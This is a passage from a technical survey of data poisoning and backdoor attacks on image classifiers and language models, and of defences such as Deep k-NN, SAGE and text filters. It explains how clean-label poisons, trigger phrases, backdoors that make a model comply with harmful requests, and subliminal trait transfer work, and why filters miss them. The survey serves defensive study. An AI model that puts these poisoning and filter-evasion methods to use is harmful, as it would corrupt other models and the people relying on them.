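The method also assumes that the model outputs a single class, but newer models often answer in sentences. In *HalluProbe*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) propose a check for vision-language models, which take an image and an instruction and reply in text. The check looks for the attacker's target word instead of the trigger. Suppose poisoned training has trained a model to output "dog" whenever the trigger appears. Guo and colleagues found that such a model also becomes slightly too likely to output "dog" in general, although the content of a clear picture normally hides this tendency.

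To bring it out, HalluProbe adds noise to a clean image and favours words that become more likely when the picture is harder to see. If s is a word's score with the original image and s′ its score with the noisy one, the adjusted score is

(1 + λ)s′ − λs.

The program generates one answer in this way and another with a method that suppresses invented content. It keeps the words that appear only in the first answer and pools them across 100 images. A clean model's invented words tend to vary from image to image, while a backdoored model keeps repeating the same word. The detection score is the most common word's share of the pool minus the second most common word's share.

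Guo and colleagues report that HalluProbe's accuracy is above 90% across six attacks and three models. It doesn't need the training data or any images with the trigger, but the defender needs full access to the model and a known backdoored model to set the threshold. The test relies on the attack changing labels and inserting a fixed target word. It also classifies only the model, so it doesn't identify which training examples to remove.

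In theory, some backdoors cannot be detected by checking the finished model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that only someone with a secret key can use, in a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one. But this attacker controls the training, or at least its randomness, whereas someone who only poisons data has to rely on the victim's ordinary training to create the backdoor.

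### Triggers and natural features

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that there is no general difference between a trigger and an ordinary feature of the data. The researchers pasted hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet and kept the label "cat". The trained model then tended to classify other things as cats when they had a hat on. Some real cats wear hats, so a detector that removed these photographs would also have to flag many other rare but genuine combinations.

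An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as a tennis ball, and deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) studies such weaknesses in models that nobody has attacked. It found that activation clustering couldn't distinguish sets of clean images from sets that included images exploiting these weaknesses.

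The hat and tennis ball examples are less relevant to BadNets because they don't involve false labels. A patched cat labelled "frog" still has a false label, which a label audit with a frozen outside model could catch. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that any detector has to assume something about the clean data or the attack, and this audit relies on the assumption that the outside model can reliably recognise cats.

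Existing backdoor defences rely on assumptions that can fail. Some assume that poisoned and clean examples are separable in the model's latent space, which isn't true of attacks like Qi and colleagues' adaptive ones. Trigger reconstruction assumes a small trigger, so it fails on one as large as a hat. Another defence assumes that training on poisons doesn't improve accuracy on clean data, but correctly labelled poisons may improve it. Some defences guarantee that a limited number of poisons can't change the result, provided the model can do well using only features that appear in many examples. This condition can fail because real datasets contain many useful features that appear in only a few examples.

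Khaddaj and colleagues' own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on photographs with a certain feature when the training set contains k others with that feature. The strength of the feature is

g(k + 1) − g(k),

the improvement from adding one more example. One more photograph of a rare breed of dog helps the model recognise that breed, whereas one more with grass in it changes almost nothing. A backdoor that works must be strong at some value of k, because the model goes from ignoring the trigger to obeying it after seeing relatively few examples. If a natural feature that appears in equally many photographs were even stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason why a defence should then prefer to flag the attacker's.

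One defense measures a feature's strength without knowing what the feature is. In a test on CIFAR-10, this involved training 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of the dataset, to estimate how much each training photograph affects the model's output on every other. Photographs with the same trigger strongly support one another, so a program searches for groups with unusually high mutual support. It runs many searches from random starting points and gives high scores to photographs that keep appearing in these groups. The defender usually deletes the highest-scoring 10%.

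The assumption can fail if there are too many poisons. With 2,500 in the data, a random half contained about 1,250, enough for the models to learn the trigger so well that one more example made no difference. The measured strength was therefore close to zero, and it separated poisons from clean photographs with an AUROC of only 0.61. Training each model on 30% of the data instead of half raised the AUROC to 0.99.

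The method did well in all eight of their tests. In one test, which used dirty-label poisons at a rate of 1.5%, the undefended model classified only 20% of photographs with the trigger correctly. The defence raised this to 85%, about the same as for photographs without the trigger. The existing defence that assumes poisons don't help clean accuracy did slightly better in this test, at 86%, but was clearly worse against one clean-label attack. SPECTRE left accuracy on photographs with the trigger at 20%, although it had near-perfect results against similar attacks in Qi and colleagues' tests, which used different networks. Khaddaj and colleagues' defence lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by between 1.6 and 3.3 percentage points. It also requires training 100,000 models to check one dataset, which few companies could afford.

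## Clean-label poisoning

A clean-label attacker who wants the model to mistake one photograph of a dog for a frog has to do it with training photographs that really do show frogs. An attacker who controls the labels can just add the dog photograph to the training set with the label "frog".

Clean-label attacks include triggerless attacks and backdoors. Both usually start from photographs of the class that the attacker wants the model to wrongly predict ("frog" in the running example). In a triggerless attack, the target is the one photograph that the attacker wants the model to misclassify.

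### Triggerless attacks

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced feature collision, in which an altered frog lands next to a dog in feature space. If b is the original frog (the base image) and t is the target, the attacker looks for the image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where f(x) is the network's feature vector for x. The first term is small when the network finds x similar to the dog. The second is small when x has nearly the same pixels as the frog, and β sets how much that counts.

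Suppose β is 0.1. The unaltered frog might have a squared feature distance of 100 from the dog and a squared pixel distance of 0 from itself, for a total of 100. A copy of the dog would have a feature distance of 0 but a pixel distance of 3,000, for a total of 300. A slightly altered frog with a feature distance of 1 and a pixel distance of 40 has a total of 5, so the search favours images like this.

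The attack works best when the company takes a network that someone else has trained, freezes it, and trains only a new final layer, which is a common form of transfer learning. The frozen network places the poison beside the target, so a final layer that learns the poison's label tends to give the target the same one. Shafahi and colleagues attacked a classifier of dogs and fish in this way, with one poison among about 1,800 training photographs, and succeeded for all 1,099 targets they tried. They warn that 100% isn't typical, because their final layer had more adjustable weights than there were training photographs and so could fit every photograph, including the poison.

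A single poisoned frog image failed when all the network's layers were trained. Training changed the early layers until the poison's features were again close to those of other frogs, and the target stayed in its own class. The attack needed 50 poisoned images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, to reach a success rate of about 60%.

Later attacks combine several poisons. The convex polytope attack, from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), surrounds the target with poisons in feature space, and *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) places the target near the centre of the poisons. In both attacks, photographs labelled "frog" surround a target dog, though each photograph can be further from the dog in feature space than in a feature collision.

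Gradient matching, also called Witches' Brew, doesn't need the poisons to be near the target. Each training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction, called its gradient. The attacker works out which direction would make the model classify the target as a frog, then alters real frog images so that training on them pushes the parameters roughly that way. FLIP, the label attack described earlier, relies on a similar idea. The evidence is in the poisons' effect on training, so a detector that checks only their positions may find nothing.

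### Clean-label backdoors

A model learns very little from a patch on correctly labelled frogs, since it can already recognise the frogs without it. In a label-consistent backdoor, the attacker therefore first alters each frog so that a network finds it hard to recognise, then adds the patch. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues tested this attack in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), along with the hidden-trigger backdoor, which is closer to feature collision. In a hidden-trigger backdoor, the attacker moves each frog towards a patched photograph of another class in feature space, so the patch itself never appears in the training data. Both kinds of poison have features that fit their labels badly, but only label-consistent poisons also have a patch in common.

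In Narcissus, the attacker searches for a faint pattern that a network treats as very strong evidence of a frog, and adds it to some of the frog images. These poisoned images fit their labels better than ordinary frog images do, so comparing labels with features is unlikely to expose them. But they all contain the same pattern, which may set them apart as a group.

In Wicked Oddities, the attacker uses an existing trigger and focuses on choosing which frog photographs to add it to, because some contribute much more to an attack than others.

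### Why routine checks pass them

Comparing the labels with the photographs reveals nothing wrong, because the labels are correct. Held-out accuracy hardly changes either. It fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points in the attacks on dogs and fish, and *SAGE* reports that a model with a Narcissus backdoor that worked 91% of the time still had 95% accuracy.

A human reviewer has to notice the alteration. Shafahi and colleagues found that a copy of the target blended in at 30% opacity was often hard to see in CIFAR-10's tiny images, while one at 50% was noticeable. They add that a reviewer is unlikely to suspect the poisons without knowing the target or seeing the poisons side by side. For example, 50 dog images that each contain the same faint bird would look much more suspicious together than any one would alone.

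Some poisons that researchers call clean-label are easy for a person to spot. When Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated earlier attacks, feature collision made one image of a cat unrecognisable, and the convex polytope attack, which could change each pixel value by up to 25.5 out of 255, left an image of an aeroplane covered in noise. "Cat" is hardly the right label for an unrecognisable picture, so at least the first image fails the usual definition of clean-label. For their own benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues lowered the limit on pixel changes to 8 out of 255.

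Small changes can also evade a program that learns what a class normally looks like. Smutny (2025) trained one such program for each handwritten digit in MNIST, and they caught every altered digit only when the changes reached 20% to 30% of the pixel range. The programs also raised many false alarms, because their threshold was the average score of clean digits. This is one small experiment on very simple images, but the changes needed to catch every altered digit were at least six times larger than the benchmark allows.

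### Correct labels in the wrong neighbourhood

A feature-collision poison looks much like an example with a flipped label in feature space, so a test for wrong labels can catch it even though a person would call the label right. The attacker can't easily avoid this, because the attack depends on the poison's position among the dogs in that space.

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) built a detector on this idea in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. Deep k-NN is a variant of the neighbour test used in label audits. It deletes a photograph unless its label is the most common, or tied for most common, among its k nearest neighbours. The company then trains its model on the remaining photographs.

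Suppose five poisoned frogs surround one dog. With k = 12, each poison's neighbours are the other four poisons and eight real dogs, so the program deletes it. With k = 6, its neighbours are the other four poisons and two dogs, so the program keeps it. If k is more than twice the number of poisons, the poisons can't be a majority of any example's neighbours. The defender doesn't know how many poisons there are, so Peri and colleagues recommend a k of one to two times the size of the largest class. With a larger k, a real dog's neighbours may include so many frogs that the program deletes the dog.

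The test can fail if the target belongs to a rare class. *Bullseye Polytope* reports that most poisons pass when they outnumber the photographs in the target's class. Peri and colleagues suggest copying the photographs in small classes until every class is the same size. This made the defence almost perfect in their experiments, but they used only five poisons at a time.

Deep k-NN found 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and all 510 convex-polytope poisons, but most of what it deleted was clean. In the first test it removed 0.6% of the clean photographs, or about 300 for every 50 poisons. Peri and colleagues counted only poisons from attacks that had worked without a defence, which makes the test easier because poisons that never got near the target are less likely to have labels that differ from their neighbours'.

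Dey and Islam got their best results against label poisoning with features from an outside network, but such features may not reveal a feature-collision poison. An attacker designs the poison against a particular network, or several, and an unrelated network may correctly place it among the frogs, where it doesn't stand out. The company's own model can also be useless for detection once it has trained on the poisons, because full training moves them back among the frogs. The most revealing features should therefore come from the network the attacker targeted, before it is trained on the suspect data.

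### Isolated gradients

EPIC, which Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman published in 2022, calculates each example's gradient while the model trains, groups examples with similar gradients, and continues training without any that remain isolated. The defender needs no verified examples, but EPIC may drop harmless photographs along with poisons, because a photograph of a frog in a strange pose, for example, may also have an unusual gradient.

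### Searching with two known poisons

*SAGE* starts from photographs that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. Its main tests on CIFAR-10 use 22 of them, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

So few examples are not enough to train an ordinary classifier, so the defender first trains a feature network on a different dataset, CIFAR-100. In each round, the network predicts the classes of some photographs from their similarity to labeled ones, and it gradually learns to give photographs of the same class similar features. Training takes about 30 minutes, and the defender can then freeze the network and reuse it.

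To check a suspect photograph, the program measures its similarity sⱼ to each verified photograph j, where 1 means that their feature vectors point in the same direction. The photograph's score is

Σ gⱼ exp(τsⱼ) / Σ exp(τsⱼ),

where gⱼ is 1 if photograph j is a poison and 0 if it's clean. The score is a weighted share of poisons among the 22, and τ controls how strongly the closest ones dominate. The program deletes any photograph that scores 0.5 or more. It can check 50,000 photographs in four minutes.

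For example, with τ = 13, a poisoned frog scores 0.99 if its similarity is 0.9 to both known poisons, 0.5 to the two clean frogs and 0.2 to the other 18 photographs. An ordinary frog with similarities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2 to the same three groups scores 0.21 and stays. *SAGE* reports a learned τ of 13.0 in one comparison and 3.5 in another, for what seems to be the same setting. At 3.5, the poisoned frog would score just under 0.5 and pass, because the 18 unrelated photographs would have much more influence on the score.

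*SAGE* compares the method with Deep k-NN, EPIC and Meta-Sift. Meta-Sift is Zeng and colleagues' method for picking out clean data, and here it deletes the 1,000 lowest-ranked photographs. Of the 50,000 photographs, 500 were poisons. The table shows the results when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16 out of 255. Each entry gives the number of poisons among the deleted photographs, then the attack success rate after training on the rest.

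| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Deep k-NN | EPIC | Meta-Sift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 25% | 497 of 769; 0% | 85 of 273; 10% | 454 of 9,190; 0% | 42 of 1,000; 25% |
| Bullseye polytope | 100% | 496 of 832; 0% | 176 of 363; 0% | 481 of 9,237; 15% | 84 of 1,000; 35% |
| Gradient matching | 95% | 480 of 897; 5% | 39 of 225; 10% | 60 of 20,174; 5% | 51 of 1,000; 40% |

Including the limits of 8 and 22, there were nine tests of 20 runs each. SAGE found an average of between 480 and 500 of the 500 poisons in each test, although some individual runs found fewer. It never left more than one attack in 20 working. Between 35% and 51% of the photographs it deleted were clean, but these photographs made up less than 1.1% of the clean data.

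Deep k-NN did far worse than in Peri and colleagues' tests, finding between 19 and 219 poisons on average. One likely reason is that many poisons never got close to the target. Feature collision succeeded in only 15% to 35% of runs even without a defence, and gradient matching doesn't require poisons to be close to the target. Deep k-NN also deleted about 187 clean photographs in every test, presumably much the same ones each time.

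### Attacks that fail with most of their poisons in place

Deep k-NN left most of the poisons in the data, but no attack succeeded more than 20% of the time after this defense. Against gradient matching, EPIC deleted about 40% of the data but only 12% of the poisons. Deleting the same number of photographs at random would have removed more than three times as many poisons. Attack success still fell from 95% to 5%.

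A few poisons may cause most of an attack's effect, and a detector that removes those can stop the attack without finding the rest. Deep k-NN should be good at this, because the poisons closest to the target are most likely to have labels that differ from their neighbours' labels. But retraining on slightly different data can also stop an attack by accident. Peri and colleagues tested this by deleting 10% of the data at random, which stopped 12.5% of the feature-collision attacks and 33% of the convex-polytope ones. The *SAGE* comparison doesn't include a random-deletion control.

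Its accuracy figures raise another doubt. In the gradient-matching test with the smallest pixel changes, held-out accuracy was 94.9% without a defence and 89.7% after Deep k-NN deleted about 205 photographs. Deleting 0.4% of the training set shouldn't lower accuracy by five percentage points. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 photographs, accuracy fell by almost six points after Deep k-NN deleted 220, but didn't fall after SAGE deleted 187. The models may have differed in more than their training data, and if so, some of the apparent protection didn't come from the detectors. The counts of poisons found by SAGE and Deep k-NN are more reliable because they don't depend on retraining.

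SAGE was also less thorough on Tiny ImageNet, where it found 126 of 250 poisons. The attack worked in six of 20 runs before SAGE was applied and in two afterward, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Results on clean-label backdoors

*SAGE* also tested Narcissus and three versions of Wicked Oddities, which used a patch (BadNets), a blended image (Blended) and a wave pattern (SIG). Each attack poisoned 500 photographs in CIFAR-10. The comparison included FLARE, a 2025 method that uses all of a network's layers to look for suspicious clusters. The table gives attack success rates after each defence, with held-out accuracy in the last row.

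| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion training | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% | 4% | 12% | 10% | 5% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 27% | 89% | 90% | 81% | 7% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 46% | 94% | 56% | 57% | 10% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 34% | 94% | 76% | 76% | 7% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 93–95% | 90–95% | 90–94% | 91–95% | 46–55% |

Activation clustering almost eliminated Narcissus but did nothing against the three Wicked attacks. The Narcissus pattern is such strong evidence of a frog that its poisons probably form their own cluster, whereas the Wicked poisons evidently don't. Confusion training did well in Qi and colleagues' own tests, but here two of the Wicked attacks still worked more than three-quarters of the time. FLARE stopped every attack, but it deleted so much data that the resulting classifier was wrong about half the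 time.

SAGE was the only method that substantially weakened all four attacks without ruining the model. But the triggers still worked between 13% and 46% of the time, which is a poor result for the company. These figures compare the methods on protection rather than recall, because *SAGE* doesn't report how many of the backdoor poisons each one found.

### Finding the first poisons

The 22 photographs to be checked must include two poisons, which someone first has to find in a set of 50,000. At a poison rate of 1%, a reviewer who recognised every poison would need to look at about 200 random photographs on average to find two. In Zeng and colleagues' study, professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons of this kind. A reviewer who caught 14% would need to look at about 1,400 photographs, and would also wrongly flag some clean ones. If the set contained 50 poisons instead of 500,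 the same reviewer would need to look at about 14,000.

If the company learns that its model misreads a particular dog, it could narrow the search by examining the frogs closest to that dog in feature space. A backdoor is likely to leave more clues, because the attacker has to keep submitting photographs with the trigger. But a triggerless attack may cause only one wrong answer, and the company may never hear about it.

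*SAGE* takes its two known poisons from the attack it then searches for. It doesn't test whether poisons from one attack help find those from another, or what happens if the reviewer mistakes a poison for a clean photograph. When the defender picked the clean examples at random rather than in equal numbers from each class, the method needed about five known poisons to find most of the others, and it deleted 1,500 to 2,200 clean photographs instead of a few hundred.

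An attacker who expected this search could make the poisons less alike, so that finding two of them wouldn't help much in finding the other 498. *SAGE* suggests that this would weaken each poison, but leaves testing it to future work.

Defenders can get confirmed examples of poisoned data much more easily when the attacker uses a public tool. Nightshade alters pictures so that an image generator trained on them learns the wrong associations, while the picture and its caption still look right to a person. Anyone can run Nightshade on their own pictures to make as many poisoned examples as they want, each with a clean original for comparison. LightShed, a detector from 2025, reportedly recognises images treated with Nightshade. That would be bad for artists who rely on Nightshade, but it is little evidence that defenders could detect an attacker who has written a private method.

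### Looking for the target class in a finished model

Detection is harder for a company that has only the finished model. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, try to identify which class a backdoor makes the model predict. They freeze the model and train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, for each class. They then measure how large each adapter's change is and how closely it aligns with the model's existing parameters. If a backdoor already makes the model predict "frog", a small, well-aligned change should be enough to produce that prediction.

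The auditor does this once with clean photographs and once with synthetic images made from the model. If both runs give the same class, the auditor accepts it, and otherwise considers a longer list of classes. The method's first choice was right 87% of the time against dirty-label backdoors with a poison rate of 20%.

Both versions identified the wrong class for three of the four networks tested with the Narcissus attack on CIFAR-10. The longer lists, of two to four classes, included the correct class for three of the four networks. This is weak evidence that the lists are informative, because random lists of the same lengths would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

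Arazzi and Nocera then remove the suspected backdoor for each class on the list and keep the version that stops the attack. On one network, this clearly identified the right class, because removing its backdoor cut attack success by 54 percentage points while the other three removals had no effect. But measuring attack success normally requires the trigger, which their auditor isn't supposed to have.

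They blame the failure on the lack of false labels, which leaves no unusual shortcut from other classes for the adapters to learn. Activation clustering, by contrast, reduced Narcissus to 4% in the *SAGE* tests because it had access to the training photographs. So someone who has the data may be able to stop an attack fairly easily even if it is hard to find in a finished model.

### What the attacker pays for stealth

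A clean-label attack can require many poisoned examples. Against a fully trained network, Shafahi and colleagues needed 50 to change one answer 60% of the time. The attack may also work only under the conditions the attacker planned for.

Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated four clean-label attacks in roughly their original settings, where the attacks succeeded 69% to 92% of the time, and then changed one condition at a time. Using random crops and flips in training, which is standard practice, cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51% and that of convex polytope from 88% to 19%. Feature collision fell to 7% when the target was a mirror image of the photograph the attacker had planned for. Feature collision, convex polytope and the hidden-trigger backdoor all succeeded less than 20% of the time when the victim's network had a different design from the attacker's.

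Their benchmark gave every attack the same conditions, with a poison rate of 1% and pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Final layer only, known network | Final layer only, unknown network | All layers trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
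| Gradient matching | Not tested | Not tested | 26% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

The rates in the last column, except gradient matching's, are so low that ordinary mistakes could explain much of them. For comparison, Tran and colleagues' dirty-label backdoor worked about 90% of the time with half as many poisons, though its trigger didn't have to stay within the same pixel limit.

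On Tiny ImageNet, with all layers trained from scratch and only 250 poisons, bullseye polytope succeeded 44% of the time and gradient matching 32%. Newer attacks lose less effectiveness by keeping labels correct. In the *SAGE* tests, Narcissus worked 91% of the time with 500 poisons. Gradient matching succeeded 75% of the time in those tests under the benchmark's pixel limit, helped by the attacker's knowledge of the company's network design.

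An attacker can increase the chance of success by changing the pixels more, but this also makes the poisons easier to find. As *SAGE* raised the limit on pixel changes from 8 to 16 to 22, gradient matching's success rate without a defence rose from 75% to 95% to 100%, and the average number of its poisons that Deep k-NN found rose from 19 to 39 to 56. Bullseye polytope already worked every time at the lowest limit, and the average number of its poisons found rose from 65 to 176 to 219.

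## Poisoned text and language models

A language model learns in several stages, none of which uses class labels like "cat" and "frog". In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. Instruction tuning then trains it on instructions paired with good responses. In preference training, it is given two responses to the same prompt and learns to favour the one that a person or another model ranked higher.

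We can still ask whether a careful person would call a training example right, but the question is about something different at each stage.

| Stage | What plays the part of the label | Dirty poison | Clean poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The next word | An article that turns into gibberish | A fluent article that the attacker wrote to spread a bias |
| Instruction tuning | The response | A wrong answer | A right answer to an instruction that contains a trigger |
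| Preference training | The ranking | The worse response ranked first | A fair ranking that the attacker picked for its side effects |

The four categories change most in pretraining. Each word is the label for the words before it and part of the input for the words after it, so an attacker can't change a label without also changing an input, and label poisoning is no longer a separate category. Injection is the natural method because anyone can publish a web page. A backdoor becomes a link between a trigger phrase and the text that follows it.

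Instruction tuning is more like the case of the photographs. Suppose a company trains a model to judge film reviews, and the attacker's trigger is the word "Seriously". A dirty-label example pairs the review "Seriously, two hours I'll never get back" with the answer "positive". A clean-label example pairs "Seriously, a joy from start to finish" with the same answer. Both link the trigger to "positive", but only the dirty-label example is labelled incorrectly.

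Many instructions have no single right response, though. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which 100 to 500 politically slanted responses gave a model a bias that spread beyond the topics in those examples. Someone checking the data might call one such response one-sided, but not wrong. Fendley and colleagues suggest measuring how many of an attacker's labels people would disagree with, instead of classifying a whole attack as clean-label or dirty-label.

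### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported what was then the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models normally train on more text, so the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the standard version of the smallest.

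The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then hundreds of random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is

exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability that a model gives to each of the n tokens, given those before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if adding the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training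 tokens.

Two other backdoors followed the same pattern. One made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German after the trigger. Its success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, and hardly at all on their share of the data. The other, added during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), made a model comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to its success.

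Souly and colleagues trained no model larger than 13 billion parameters, and more complicated behaviour might require more poisoned documents. They also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Extra training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. They left data filtering to future work, so their results don't show how many of the 250 documents a filter would have caught.

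### Why larger corpora are harder to filter

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker has to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. In a corpus of 100 million documents, 0.1% is 100,000 poisoned documents. A filter that caught all of them but also flagged 0.1% of clean documents would raise about 100,000 false alarms, so about half of its flags would be correct.

If the attacker needs only 250 poisoned documents, the filter still raises 100,000 false alarms, but only one flag in 400 is correct. In a corpus of a billion documents, one in 4,000 would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct in the smaller corpus, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.00025%.

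One person reading a document a minute would need about 42 working weeks to get through everything the filter flagged, but deleting it all would remove only 0.1% of the company's clean text.

The filter might stop the attack without catching every poisoned document. The attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250, so removing 60% of the 250 could be enough. But an attacker who expected this could plant 625 documents, and 250 would remain after filtering.

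### What each text filter can see

A perplexity filter uses a language model to find text that is hard to predict. It should easily detect the random tokens in Souly and colleagues' documents. These were drawn from a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so no model can predict them with an average perplexity below about 200,000. But the filter would also flag many harmless web pages of serial numbers, code and garbled text.

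A short trigger is harder to detect, especially in a long text. Suppose a model gives each word of a 500-word article a probability of 1/20, and the attacker inserts one nonsense word with a probability of one in a million. The article's perplexity rises only from 20 to 20.4. In a ten-word sentence, the same word raises it from 20 to about 53. ONION, a common defence, therefore removes each word in turn and checks whether the rest becomes more fluent. Fendley and colleagues found that nearly all the attacks tested against ONION still worked. Some used several trigger words, so removing one barely helped, while others used a grammatical phrase, a sentence structure or a writing style. A perplexity filter would also be unlikely to flag fluent German after an English paragraph, except at the point where the language changes.

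Counting repeated phrases can reveal a trigger that reads naturally if the attacker uses the same words each time. The defender compares how often each word or phrase appears in the suspect data and in a trusted reference. If the text is labelled, the defender can also look for words that nearly always come with one label. Fendley and colleagues report that this worked against an attack called BITE, which spreads its trigger over several natural-looking words. Counting won't reveal a trigger that consists of a style or topic unless it noticeably changes the vocabulary.

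A model judge is a language model used to check whether each response fits its instruction. It can catch dirty poisons that a word count misses, such as a fluent but false answer with no repeated phrase. It has no basis for flagging a clean poison, because the response fits the instruction. Model judges are also less suited to pretraining text, because a web page has no paired instruction.

In trigger recovery, the defender looks for a phrase that changes the trained model's behaviour, then searches the corpus for it. Neural Cleanse reconstructs image triggers by adjusting pixels a little at a time, but words can't be adjusted in small steps. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10¹⁴ possible three-word triggers.

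Word counts can shorten the search. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) picks candidate words by their frequency, then compares how strongly each one affects the model. The real trigger had a much higher attack success rate than the other candidates. This method suits backdoors with a fixed trigger word, whether their labels are clean or dirty, but a triggerless attack has no trigger to recover.

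### Clean-label text backdoors

An attacker may want a hate-speech filter to pass any message that contains a trigger. The attacker can add the trigger to hateful training messages and label them harmless, or add it to messages that really are harmless. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, point out that the model is less likely to learn the trigger with the second method.

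An attacker who keeps the labels correct needs more poisoned examples, as with images. Fendley and colleagues cite one attack, from a 2023 paper, that reached 90% success by poisoning 0.145% of the data with wrong labels but needed 1.5% with correct ones. In SST-2, a common set of 6,920 labelled sentences from film reviews, that would mean poisoning about 10 and 104 sentences respectively.

The size of the gap depends on the attack and the model, so it isn't always tenfold. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, a clean-label backdoor in a small model needed a poison rate of at least 5%. Dirty labels worked at much lower rates, although at 0.2% the attack succeeded only about 40% of the time. Kirci and Gursoy made clean-label attacks more effective by choosing examples that were already difficult for a model, much as Wicked Oddities does with photographs.

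Changing text without changing its meaning is harder than changing pixels, because a single added "no" can reverse that meaning. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) describes an attack in which a language model rewrites correctly labelled texts in a chosen style, and the style serves as the trigger. This leaves no odd word for ONION to remove. According to Fendley and colleagues, CUBE, a detector that looks for unusual clusters in a model's internal features, can work well against style triggers, but it had little effect on another clean-label attack.

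Some clean-label text attacks need no trigger. In *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021), the attacker changes words in correctly labelled sentences to move them close to one target sentence in feature space. The changed sentences look natural to a reader. One poison was closer to its target than any ordinary training example. In images, that closeness lets a neighbour test detect feature-collision poisons.

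### Traits passed on by harmless-looking text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, to love cats, and then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, and train another copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often says cats.

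*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that, in the original study, number lists from a teacher model that preferred owls made student models choose owls 48 percentage points more often. Teacher models with broadly harmful behaviour also passed it on, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, summarise a proof that partly explains this. If the student starts with the same parameters as the teacher did, a small enough training step on any text the teacher writes, whatever its subject, moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. As with gradient matching in images, the evidence is in how the data changes the model.

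Through subliminal learning, a company could accidentally pass on a trait when it trains one model on another's output. An attacker could also do this deliberately to poison a model, and the data would contain no wrong answers.

Gisler and colleagues tested whether a strict check on meaning would stop a teacher model from passing its preferences to a student model. The teachers rewrote sentences about unrelated subjects, such as microscopes, and a judge discarded any rewrite that didn't closely preserve the meaning. Students of a teacher that favored dolphins still chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the increase was 18 points. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals and not significant for owls. All the experiments used a single small model as both teacher and student.

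Preference data can have a similar effect without anyone writing new text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that selects pairs of responses from an existing dataset. The pairs look unrelated to a trait such as sycophancy, but training a model on them strengthens that trait. An attacker who used this method would not change any response or ranking, so there would be no altered example to find. The paper's auditing method, which tries to describe the hidden effect in words, did detect the traits.

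### When the transfer fails

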